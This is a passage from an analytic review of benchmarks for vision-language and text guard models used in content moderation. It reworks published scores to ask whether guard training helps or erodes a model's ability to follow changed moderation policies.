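Both guards score zero on three of the four relation types, so their averages of 6.6 (GuardReasoner-VL-3B) and 4.7 (LlavaGuard-7B) come entirely from gating, where they score 26.4 and 18.9. Gating is the rarest relation in the benchmark, but it is also the type used in the prompt's only example answer, which says that rule AR1 is a prerequisite for rule AR2. A model that could not do the task, or did not attempt it, could get this pattern of scores by copying the example.

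It's possible to calculate what such a model would score. Suppose it finds all *n* related pairs in a policy area and calls every one of them gating, when *g* of them really are. Its precision is *g*/*n* and its recall is 1, so its F1 for gating is

F1 = 2*g* / (*n* + *g*)

and its Macro-F1 is a quarter of that. The graphic injury policies have 34 relations, of which 8 are gating, which gives 9.5. The dangerous behaviour policies have 28 with 3 gating, which gives 4.8, and the nudity policies have 30 with 2 gating, which gives 3.1. The average is 5.8, between the scores of the two guards.

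LlavaGuard-7B fits this calculation well, with 10.0 on graphic injury and 4.2 on dangerous behaviour. The paper gives no nudity score for it and seems to have counted the missing score as zero, since only then does the average come to the published 4.7. GuardReasoner-VL-3B fits less well, with 5.9 on graphic injury, 7.7 on dangerous behaviour and 6.2 on nudity. It may have labelled only some of the pairs as gating, perhaps by copying the example only once or twice for each policy.

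Lu and colleagues argue that the zeros reflect mistakes about relations rather than formatting failures, because they scored only answers with a valid structure. However, an answer that just copies an example would also have a valid structure.

However, copying doesn't explain the whole difference between GuardReasoner-VL-3B and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The base model was given the same prompt and example but still identified some threshold shifts and overrides. Its F1 of 32.8 on overrides requires a recall of at least about 20%, so it must have found roughly six or more of the 31, while GuardReasoner-VL-3B found none. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap, although the relations come from only 24 policy statements and the paper gives no error bars. Fine-tuning evidently changed how the model responds to this request.

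The change could be erosion or masking. One reason to suspect masking is that the prompt allows only JSON output, which prevents the guard from writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict, as Liu and colleagues trained it to do. Changing the example from gating to override would be an easy way to test whether the guard is copying it. If the guard then reported only overrides, its current score would be almost useless as a measure of how well it understands policies.

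### Naming a relation and applying it

The relation task is also limited as a test of guards because it requires a model to name a relation but never to make a decision. People often follow an exception without being able to say whether it is an override or a gate. Similarly, a guard could allow the news photograph but be unable to classify the rule that permits it.

LlavaGuard, for example, was trained on overrides in the form of category permissions. It gets most of these right on its developers' own test, yet scores zero on naming overrides in RuleSafe-VL. A model can therefore have at least some ability to apply overrides even if it scores zero on naming them.

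The general models show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 is the best at recovering relations, with a score of 64.8, but gets all contexts right in only 28.5% of cases. Qwen3-VL-8B scores just 37.1 on relations but has the highest share of cases with all contexts right, at 35.4%. These results suggest that naming relations is not a good measure of the ability to use them.

Independent relations are an especially doubtful part of the task. The prompt defines a relation as "how one atomic rule affects the application of another", then asks models to report pairs in which neither rule affects the other. It also allows them to return an empty list if no relations exist. A sensible reader might leave out independent pairs, and most of the small general models score zero on them. These zeros lower all their averages but are weak evidence of how well the models understand policy.

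Relation recovery is therefore weak evidence about guards' moderation decisions. Tests of those decisions under changed policies give more direct evidence. Using such tests, Piao and colleagues report that guards trained under one policy overfit to it.

### LlavaGuard's apparent gains

LlavaGuard-7B outperforms Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both tasks that require a decision about a case, scoring 48.7 against 34.6 on sufficiency and 49.6 against 38.7 on context resolution. These gains would not show better reasoning even if the base models matched. The following table gives the percentage of each kind of case that each model answers correctly. The sufficiency figures are averages over the three policy areas.

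| Model | Decidable | Underdetermined | Compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.2 | 87.2 | 2.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 99.9 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 47.3 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.0 | 91.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 25.3 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 91.0 | 8.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 42.7 | 63.1 | 71.4 |

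Qwen2.5-VL-7B labels almost every case decidable and almost every post non-compliant. LlavaGuard-7B is right about half the time on every kind of case. On an evenly split set of cases, always giving the same answer earns a Macro-F1 of 33.3, and random guessing earns about 50. The rise from 34.6 to 48.7 on sufficiency is therefore a change from nearly constant answers to answers indistinguishable from random guessing, and the same is true of context resolution.

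LlavaGuard also gets all contexts right in 13.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing by coin flip would get two contexts right 25% of the time and three right 12.5% of the time, so this result is not evidence of skill either.

These figures make erosion hard to detect, because it can only show up on a task that the base model could already do. Under this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the base of GuardReasoner-VL-3B, recognises only 2.3% of compliant posts and gets all contexts right in only 2.1% of cases. It blocks nearly everything, including medical and educational material that the policy allows, so a guard built from it could hardly do worse at applying exceptions.

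GuardReasoner-VL-3B's result on sufficiency is unclear. The main table reports 45.6, but a table in the appendix reports 0.0 for what should be the same test with image and text. If 45.6 is correct, the guard scores about the same as its base model, which scored 47.0. A Macro-F1 of exactly zero would mean that the guard never answered a two-option question correctly, which almost certainly indicates that the scoring program could not parse its answers. Neither figure is evidence that the guard lost the ability to judge sufficiency.

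### Deciding without enough evidence

The frontier models tend to decide cases too readily. Gemini 3.1 recognises 91% of decidable cases but only 8% of underdetermined ones, and GPT-5.4 recognises 81% and 25%, respectively. If an image showed an open wound in a general feed with no stated purpose, either model would usually say that the policy settles the case, although a news report and a post meant to shock would need opposite decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 does better but still misses more than half of the underdetermined cases.

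The prompt encourages this to some extent, since it warns models not to answer "underdetermined" just because some information could in theory be missing. But the human experts scored 88.9 with the same instructions, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

Several small models err in the other direction. InternVL3.5-8B recognises 92% of underdetermined cases but only 36% of decidable ones. Defaults differ even within the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the 3B model usually answers "underdetermined" and the 7B model usually answers "decidable". So if a guard favoured a different answer from its base model, that alone would not show that it had learned or forgotten much about policies.

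Lu and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models. Adding the atomic rules and their relations to the prompt changed Macro-F1 by between −3.8 points, for GPT-5.4, and +5.5 points, for InternVL3.5-8B. Separately, they gave the models guidance to consider whether the policy had several conditions and whether these interacted, which changed Macro-F1 by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. LlavaGuard-7B gained 1.3 points from the added rules and 1.5 from the guidance, but still scored at about the level of guessing.

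RuleSafe-VL concludes that the models have trouble using policy structure, not just finding it in the text. The result with added rules supports this, although the printed version of that prompt also drops the warning against answering "underdetermined" too easily. The guidance prompt is a weaker test of reasoning than it appears, because it still requires JSON only, with the decision as the first field and a short rationale after it. A model without a hidden reasoning stage must therefore choose a decision before it can write down any of the steps it was asked to consider.

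Removing the image had a larger effect. With only the text of the post, GPT-5.4 rose from 51.7 to 68.0, Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 47.0 to 65.4 and LlavaGuard-7B from 48.7 to 60.4. The conditions aren't strictly comparable, because a case may be decidable from the text alone but underdetermined once the image is added, or the reverse. Still, LlavaGuard did better than chance on text alone, so its near-chance results with images don't mean that it can't judge sufficiency at all. General models showed the same pattern, so guard training is unlikely to be the cause.

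### Combining image and text: VLSU

Moderation by policy often depends on interpreting an image together with text that changes its meaning. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested this step on its own with a new set of 8,187 pairs, each a real image and a text query, across 15 categories of harm. Annotators separately rated the image, the text and the combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material touches on a harmful subject for an educational or informative purpose. Of the 27 possible patterns of ratings, 17 occurred.

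Models reach about 90% accuracy when the image, the text and their combination are all unsafe, where a model can get the answer from either part. Accuracy falls to between 20% and 55% when the image and the text are each safe but unsafe together, such as a photograph of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like". In 34% of the errors on combined judgments, the model had classified the image and the text correctly on their own.

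The range of 20% to 55% probably rests on only about 42 items, since Palaskar and colleagues report 126 pairs of annotator ratings for this pattern and three annotators produce three pairs per item. The result on the full benchmark is firmer. When borderline material counts as safe, the best of the 17 models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reach an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91.0 for human annotators.

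Models also tend to call a combination unsafe whenever either part is unsafe, even if the purpose is educational. This is the same kind of mistake as blocking the news photograph because it shows a wound. The pairing step in GuardReasoner-VL's training could reinforce this mistake. That step also labels the result harmless whenever it merges two harmless examples, which would be wrong for the rooftop photograph.

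Unlike RuleSafe-VL, VLSU measures how well a model recognizes harm across image and text rather than how well it reasons from policy rules, because its prompts define "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" in a sentence each and contain no policy with exceptions or thresholds. However, a model has to combine image and text correctly before it can apply a rule that depends on both, so a guard that fails at this will get such cases wrong even if it understands the rule.

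None of the 17 models is a guard, so guard training can't be responsible for their difficulties. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is the base model of GuardReasoner-VL-7B and has an F1 of 42.3 when it sorts the combinations into the three classes. Its F1 rose to 51.4 when Palaskar and colleagues had it describe the image, summarise the text, consider the two together and apply the definitions before giving a verdict. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, from 45.8 to 54.4, while three stronger models changed by about a point or less.

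These gains are larger than any Lu and colleagues obtained with their guidance prompt. The tasks differ, but the VLSU prompt also differs in letting a model write its analysis before its verdict. Palaskar and colleagues infer that weaker models have some ability to combine image and text that an ordinary prompt does not bring out. If that is true of Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any guard training, testing with a single prompt that asks for the verdict first can easily underestimate both a guard and its base model.

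## Tests that change the rules and keep the content fixed

A guard's decisions under different policies are better evidence of how it uses rules than its ability to name rule relations. Several research groups have measured these decisions, and their results look contradictory. LlavaGuard-7B follows policy changes far better than its base model on its developers' own test. QwenGuard-7B, from the same group, does worse than its base model on the SafeEditBench benchmark. The guards and their base models all fail on another benchmark, PolicyShiftBench. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests change policies in different ways, and a guard that can follow "this whole category is allowed" may still be unable to follow a new exception or notice a missing rule.

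### Permitting a whole category: the Policy Exception Rate

Helff and colleagues measure how well a guard follows exceptions with the Policy Exception Rate (PER). It is the share of unsafe images that a model correctly calls "safe" once an edited policy permits their category:

PER = correctly judged exception cases / all exception cases

The right answer in every exception case is "safe", so a model that approves everything has a PER of 100%. To allow for this, Helff and colleagues combine PER with balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe ones. The harmonic mean of the two is the Policy Exception Score (PES):

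PES = 2 × PER × balanced accuracy / (PER + balanced accuracy)

LlavaGuard-7B has a PES of 89.9, compared with 66.0 for its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The base model's PES is no better than that of a model that approves everything, which would have a PES of 66.7 and a balanced accuracy of 50.

Helff and colleagues publish PES and balanced accuracy but not PER. Solving the formula for PER gives about 72% for the base model and 89% for the guard. This 17-point gap greatly understates the difference between the models. The base model labels 71% of unsafe images "safe" even when the policy forbids them, so it would get about 71% of the exception cases right even if the exception had no effect on its answers. A better measure is how much more often a model answers "safe" once the policy permits the category.

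| Model | "Safe" when the policy forbids the image | "Safe" when the policy permits it (PER) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 70.8% | 72.2% | 1.4 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 8.6% | 88.9% | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 82.2% | 38.2 |
| ImageGuard | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0 |

The exception changed LlavaGuard's answers by 80 points and its base model's by about one. The figures are consistent with a set of about 90 exception cases, so one point is roughly one image. The exceptions had no effect on ImageGuard, an image guard from another group.

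These numbers support a claim that Helff and colleagues make from a much smaller comparison. They showed LlavaGuard and its base model four unsafe images, each under the default policy and under a policy that permitted it. LlavaGuard changed its rating every time, while the base model largely kept its first rating. They conclude that the policy had "no major impact" on the base model.

This is good evidence of transfer, because the comparison uses the exact base model and none of the test images appeared in training. But the exceptions in the test have the same form as those in the training data and permit the same nine categories, so a guard using the category-lookup shortcut would do just as well. The base model also had to follow a long prompt and give its rating before its explanation, so the result may understate its ability.

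### Replacing the whole policy: SafeEditBench

Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test guards under policies they had not seen. They took unsafe images from the LlavaGuard test set and used Nano Banana, Google's image editor, to make a safe version of each. They kept the edits as small as possible, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled 62 pairs of images under five policies, L1 to L5.

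L1 is the most permissive policy, and the annotators labelled nothing unsafe under it. L2 allows sexually suggestive content but forbids extreme violence, among other things. L3 and L4 are close to ordinary social norms. L5 is the strictest and forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it. The score is F1 for unsafe images under L2 to L5, and accuracy under L1 because it has no unsafe images.

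| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 | 32.8 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 | 41.2 |

The overall scores differ from the plain averages of the five columns, which are 49.3, 36.1 and 45.7 for the first three models, but both give the same order.

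A high score under one policy can be almost meaningless. Llama Guard scores 100 on L1 because it calls every image safe, and it finds no violations under L5. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, calls every image unsafe under L1 and has the best L5 score in the table. Flagging every image would give an F1 of about 74 under L5, which is higher than any of these models' scores.

QwenGuard-7B scores lower than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, under all five policies. The differences under L2, L3 and L4 are only 5 to 7 points and could be chance, because the set seems to have had only 118 usable images (the L1 scores are all multiples of 1/118). The difference under L1 is too large to be chance, since the base model correctly approved 56 images and the guard only 19.

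At face value, QwenGuard-7B is too strict under L1 and too lenient under L5. It flagged 84% of the images that L1 permits. Its F1 of 52.3 under L5 means it missed at least 40% of the violations, since a model that caught them all would score at least 74 regardless of false alarms. A guard that applied its own standard regardless of the policy would make both kinds of error. QwenGuard-7B may be more likely to do so here because the images come from the same collection as its training data, and familiar content had this effect on Martin and Roger's classifiers.

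Some of QwenGuard-7B's losses on SafeEditBench may instead be masking. The smaller QwenGuard-3B, trained in the same way, scores 0 under both L1 and L5. It therefore never answered "safe" under L1 and never correctly answered "unsafe" under L5, although more than half of the images violate the L5 policy. It probably answered in a form that the scoring program could not read, since it's hard to believe that it flagged everything under the most permissive policy and nothing under the strictest. Piao and colleagues also show QwenGuard-7B returning a safety assessment when they asked it a multiple-choice question about traffic.

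The L1 policy is also less clear than its labels suggest. It permits all speech except where it violates other policies, such as those on incitement to violence. The annotators labelled every image safe under L1, but a model that flags a violent image could be applying that exception.

Piao and colleagues did not test LlavaGuard-7B's base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on SafeEditBench, so their results do not show how the two models compare. They also report a separate score for each policy, but not how often a model judges the same image correctly under two policies.

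### Changing one category's conditions: PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftBench from 265 images and 28 policies. Its 2,000 test cases pair each image with about seven or eight different prompts, and all but three of the images are permitted in some prompts and blocked in others.

The policies cover seven categories of risk, including nudity, violence, regulated goods and privacy, and each is written for a particular setting. For example, the violence policy for social media blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. The violence policy for schools has no such exceptions and blocks even toy weapons. A news photograph of a bleeding victim is therefore allowed under the social media policy but blocked under the school policy. Each prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the model must block the image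 if it violates any of them.

Song and colleagues separated the description of the image from the decision. Three VLMs answered yes-or-no questions about each image, such as whether it shows real graphic violence or is a news record, and the majority answer counted. Each policy was written as a logical rule that a computer can run, so a program could work out the correct decision from those answers. A change of label between two prompts therefore always comes from the policy. The labels still depend on the VLMs having described the image correctly. Human testers agreed with them in 88% to 90% of cases.

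#### The Policy Shift Score

The Policy Shift Score (PSS) measures how often a model judges the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite answers. For each image and category, Song and colleagues pair every prompt under which the model should block the image with every prompt under which it should permit it. The score for that image and category is the share of pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly, and PSS is the average of these scores.

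If two policies block an image and two permit it, there are four pairs of one blocking and one permitting policy. A model that always answers "unsafe" is right under both blocking policies and wrong under both permitting ones. Its accuracy and precision are both 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 66.7. Its shift score is 0, because it gets only one side of every pair right. If the model permitted the image under one of the two permitting policies, its accuracy would be 75% and its shift score 50.

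In general, if a model is right under a share *a* of the blocking policies and a share *b* of the permitting ones, its score for the image is

*a* × *b*

because every pair combines one policy of each kind. A model that flips a coin for every prompt gets each side right half the time and scores about 25 on average. A model can score below 25 simply by sticking to one answer, so a low score doesn't mean that it misreads policies more often than a coin would.

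#### Results for guards and their base models

The table gives averages over the two halves of the benchmark. Each 3B and 7B guard is built on the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size. Piao and colleagues trained SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B with RL.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (base) | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
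| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 47.2 | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |

At 7B, guard training raises F1 from 20.6 for the base model to 57.9 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B, but accuracy stays about the same, close to 50% for both. The base model usually outputs "safe" and the guard outputs "unsafe" more often, which raises F1 on a test where half of the cases should be blocked. Song and colleagues take the F1 scores as a sign that these guards recognise risky content but don't follow the policy. They are right that the guards don't follow the policy, but an F1 of 58 is weak evidence that the guards recognise risky content, since always answering "unsafe" would give 66.7.

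GuardReasoner-VL-7B and QwenGuard-7B have about twice their base model's shift score, but this doesn't show that they read the policy better. A model that ignored the policy and departed from its usual answer at random on a share *q* of prompts would have an expected shift score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is about 10.6% when *q* is 0.12. Inconsistency alone could therefore produce the two models' scores. Real policy reading would also raise accuracy well above 50%, and neither model's accuracy is that high.

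The results do not show that guard training erodes this ability either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts with a shift score of 4.8, so guard training could lower it by at most 4.8 points, and SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B's score of 4.0 is practically the same. The three guards were trained differently, but their training did not transfer to this task, and all of them score close to a base model that can barely do it. QwenGuard-7B's result is especially informative because the model was trained on LlavaGuard's data, which has many category-wide exceptions, but evidently did not learn from it to apply exceptions that depend on what else the image shows.

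The task is hard for small models but not impossible. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 27.4, while PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained for the task from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 72.1. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer general model, rises from 4.4 to 17.8 when it reasons before giving its verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may therefore be capable of more than it has shown, and a prompt that raised its score would leave more room to detect a loss.

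Some policies also conflict with a model's likely defaults. One privacy policy, for an identity-check service, blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card, so a landscape is a violation. On the half of the benchmark that uses this policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 4.7% of the privacy cases right.

### Training on thousands of policies: DynaGuard

Some text guards were trained on far more varied policies than any of the image guards from Qwen2.5-VL described so far, which makes them a useful comparison. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of models to judge whether a chatbot has followed a list of its operator's rules. These rules cover much more than harm. One is "Do not give discounts", and another limits returns to orders from the last 60 days.

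The team wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined and reworded these rules to make 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules but some with dozens. A language model then wrote a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because it judges single rules more reliably than long lists. A conversation counted as a violation if it broke any rule.

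To make DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from ordinary safety datasets, which they had rewritten as simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". They ran one pass of SFT, in which a third of the examples included reasoning, and then RL on 11,000 examples. Each DynaGuard model can either reason first or answer at once.

The DynaBench test set has 543 conversations with policies of up to 91 rules, none of which appear in training. Qwen3-8B scores an F1 of 60.7 on it, and DynaGuard-8B scores 73.1. Hoover and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on different data to find out what produced the improvement.

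| Training data for Qwen3-4B | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Training on safety data nearly doubled the model's score on WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful conversations, but raised its DynaBench score by less than 7 points. Training on varied policies raised the DynaBench score much more and also improved harm recognition. The shortcut argument predicts this pattern.

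Guards with a fixed list of harms do even worse on DynaBench. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *AdaGuard* that the 4B and 8B versions of one such guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen, caught only about 2% of violations and had an F1 of about 4. They supplied the DynaBench policy as context, but the guard still classified conversations by its own categories. Those categories don't cover a chatbot wrongly promising a discount, so the low scores reflect a mismatch between the guard and the task more than how well the guard can read a policy.

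### Deleting the rule that a conversation breaks

A guard may score well on new policies without checking which rules are in force. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only the broken rule or rules from the policy, which changed the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

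They also removed the policy entirely. All three models then answered "safe" in almost every case, and their F1 fell below 6. So DynaGuard-8B does depend on having a policy in its prompt, but it is weak at detecting when one particular rule has been removed.

In a third test, Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B's fell 2.8 points. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost no accuracy.

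Li and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that tuning has "eroded" the policy reasoning that ordinary instruction-following models retain.

DynaGuard-8B is built on Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues compared it only with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B might score higher than Qwen3-4B, which would make the loss greater than it appears, but nobody seems to have reported its score. Li and colleagues also treat DynaGuard as a guard that does not reason, although it has a reasoning mode. If they ran it without that mode, it is not fair to compare its score with the 82% that Qwen3-4B achieved with reasoning.

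The 64% and 36% may also refer to different sets of conversations. A verdict can change from "unsafe" to "safe" only if the model first said "unsafe". Judging by Li and colleagues' reported accuracy and F1, Qwen3-4B correctly flagged only about 37 violations, while DynaGuard-8B flagged about 100. If the percentages cover only the violations each model flagged, Qwen3-4B's result is based on a small set of conversations that were probably the clearest violations. If they cover all violations, a model gets credit for conversations it would have approved anyway.

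The reordering test gives little support to the claim of erosion. With the rules reordered, DynaGuard-8B was still slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B (74.2% against 72.8%), and it gave the same verdict across different orders more often (86.7% of cases against 79.6%). However, its accuracy fell more than Qwen3-4B's, which suggests that it had learned to rely somewhat on the position of rules.

#### A comparison with the right base model

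Li and colleagues' other results do include a matched pair, DynaGuard-4B and Qwen3-4B. They tested both models on the original DynaBench and on an altered version. To make the altered version, they shuffled the rules in half of the examples, deleted the broken rules from 30% of the violating examples, and relabeled those examples "safe".

When rules were deleted, DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 56.9% to 63.1%. These results don't clearly show that Qwen3-4B handles the change better, because deleting rules makes more of the correct answers "safe", which favours a model that rarely flags anything. A model that approved every conversation would go from 51% to about 66%, which is higher than either model's accuracy after the deletion.

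Separate counts of the violations each model caught and the permitted conversations it wrongly flagged are more informative. We can estimate both from the published accuracy and F1 if the altered set has the make-up that Li and colleagues describe.

| Test set | Model | Violations caught | Permitted conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Qwen3-4B | 13% | 1% |
| Original | DynaGuard-4B | 67% | 23% |
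| Altered | Qwen3-4B | 20% | 14% |
| Altered | DynaGuard-4B | 67% | 44% |

On the original test, DynaGuard-4B flags violations 44 points more often than permitted conversations, and its base model does so 12 points more often. On the altered test, the differences shrink to about 22 and 6 points. The guard loses much of its advantage but still tells the two kinds of conversation apart better than its base model, so its training partly transfers to the altered test and does not erode this ability. The estimates are rough, and the base model's false alarms rise more than the deletions can easily explain, so the two tests may also differ in some other way.

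DynaGuard's training data may explain why it struggles with deleted rules. A language model wrote each conversation for a particular policy, and in some of them a user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. A guard could learn that such pressure often precedes a violation and use it as a cue. The policies varied, but the training set did not systematically include the same conversation both with and without the broken rule in the policy, so nothing taught the guard not to rely on the cue.

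Feng and colleagues tested DynaGuard on a wider range of policy changes. They used records of what AI agents did with software tools, and edited the policies' permissions, conditions, thresholds and exceptions without changing the records. DynaGuard-8B was right in 64.1% of cases, compared with 80.1% on DynaBench. GPT-5.2 fell less, from 83.1% to 76.1%. The harder policy changes may account for only part of DynaGuard's drop, because agent records are also a new kind of content for it. Feng and colleagues did not test its base model.

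### Why the results differ

QwenGuard-7B is the best case for comparing the image tests because Piao et al. and Song et al. between them ran both it and its base model on three of the tests.

| Test | What changes in the policy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's test | It permits one or more of nine familiar categories | 57.1 | 84.6 |
| SafeEditBench | A different policy replaces it | 48.7 | 32.8 |
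| PolicyShiftBench (PSS) | The conditions and exceptions within a category change | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The score on LlavaGuard's test covers ordinary cases as well as exceptions, so some of the 27-point gain comes from better harm recognition. Because the two guards had the same training data, LlavaGuard-7B's results make it likely that the rest comes from following the exceptions.

QwenGuard-7B seems to have learned something narrow from those exceptions. L1, the most permissive policy in SafeEditBench, means almost the same as an exception for every category at once. A guard that had learned what it means for a policy to permit something should do well under L1, but QwenGuard-7B gets 16% right. Unless unreadable answers caused most of those errors, it had learned to respond to a particular wording. PolicyShiftBench also requires the guard to recognize that the policy allows news photographs and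 that the image is one, and a list of permitted categories doesn't help with that.

DynaGuard had much more varied training than QwenGuard-7B and improves on rules it has never seen, while QwenGuard-7B's results show no sign of this improvement. DynaGuard has difficulty when a conversation still looks like a violation but the rule against it has been removed. Both guards handle the kinds of policy change that their training data contained and do poorly on others.

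None of these tests shows that a guard lost an ability its base model clearly had. On LlavaGuard's exceptions and on PolicyShiftBench, the base models had almost none of the ability being tested. On SafeEditBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged more than half of the images under a policy that permits them all, and QwenGuard-7B's lower scores may partly reflect its answer format. The deletion test is the most promising for finding a loss, because Qwen3-4B got 82% of the cases right when it reasoned first. Running that test on Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, would show whether DynaGuard-8B's 36% is a loss.

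## Controlled training experiments

The gap that Li and colleagues found between DynaGuard-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B may have existed before any guard training. Comparing a guard with its exact base model avoids this problem, but shows only the combined effect of all the training choices. QwenGuard-7B scores below its base on SafeEditBench, which could be due to its developers' choice of images, policy, answer format, training method or number of passes through the data.

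To find out what caused a change, researchers have to train the same base model several times and vary only one part of the training. If two copies of a model learn from the same images under different policies, any difference between them comes from the policies, apart from chance variation between runs. Few researchers have done this with guard models, and most controlled experiments on changed rules use games and puzzles.

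### SafeGuard-VL: descriptions first, then policies

Piao and colleagues experimented on Qwen2.5-VL-7B while developing a guard model, SafeGuard-VL. Their method has two stages, and the first teaches the model to describe harmful images without judging them. They collected about 100,000 harmful images from the internet and had Qwen2.5-VL caption each one. The captions tended to leave out explicit details, so they used a more permissive model, Gemma 27B, to add them. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce the corrected captions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

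According to the theory of SFT described earlier, starting from the base model's own captions should limit forgetting. Piao and colleagues say that Gemma changed only the necessary words. But they also prompted Gemma to delete anything unrelated to the harm and to write a highly detailed description, so the final captions may be quite different from the originals.

The second stage is RL with the policy in the prompt. It reuses LlavaGuard's training set and rewards the model when its verdict matches the label.

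On UnsafeBench, a benchmark of harmful images, F1 rose from 41.7 for the base model to 67.0 after the caption stage and 72.2 after RL. A model trained on captions without the restored details reached only 53.2, so those details account for about half of the first stage's gain. This is good evidence that learning to describe harm improves harm recognition, but the experiment didn't test policy changes, because the prompt contained the same OpenAI content policy throughout.

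For SafeEditBench, where the policy does change, Piao and colleagues report a version trained with RL alone, without the captions. It has the same base model and training data as QwenGuard-7B, so comparing the two is close to a controlled comparison of RL with SFT.

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B (SFT) | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 |
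| SafeGuard-VL, RL only | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 |

RL gained less than SFT on LlavaGuard's own test and lost much less on SafeEditBench, although QwenGuard-7B's answer format may explain part of its loss there. Piao and colleagues' method generalises better than QwenGuard-7B but scores three points below the base model it started from, although they conclude that it achieves "superior cross-policy generalization". Adding safe, edited copies of the training images raised the score to 49.4, less than a point above the base. Putting a policy in the prompt during RL therefore produced no clear transfer to new policies. The edited copies teach a model to notice small visual differences, but they don't show it the same image under two policies.

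### Training under one policy at a time

A second set of runs bears more directly on fixed-policy training. Piao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B under a single SafeEditBench policy, using either SFT or RL, and tested each copy under all five policies. The policies range from L1, which permits everything, to L5, the strictest. The L1 column gives accuracy, and the others give F1 for unsafe images.

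| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SFT on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| SFT on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| RL on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| SFT on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

SFT on L1, where every label is "safe", produced a model that calls every image safe. It scores perfectly under L1 but has an F1 of zero wherever there are violations. The theory predicts this collapse for a constant label, and the only run with a constant label was also the only one that collapsed. The result is therefore evidence about training on a constant label, but it is little evidence about guards with a single policy that forbids some images and allows others.

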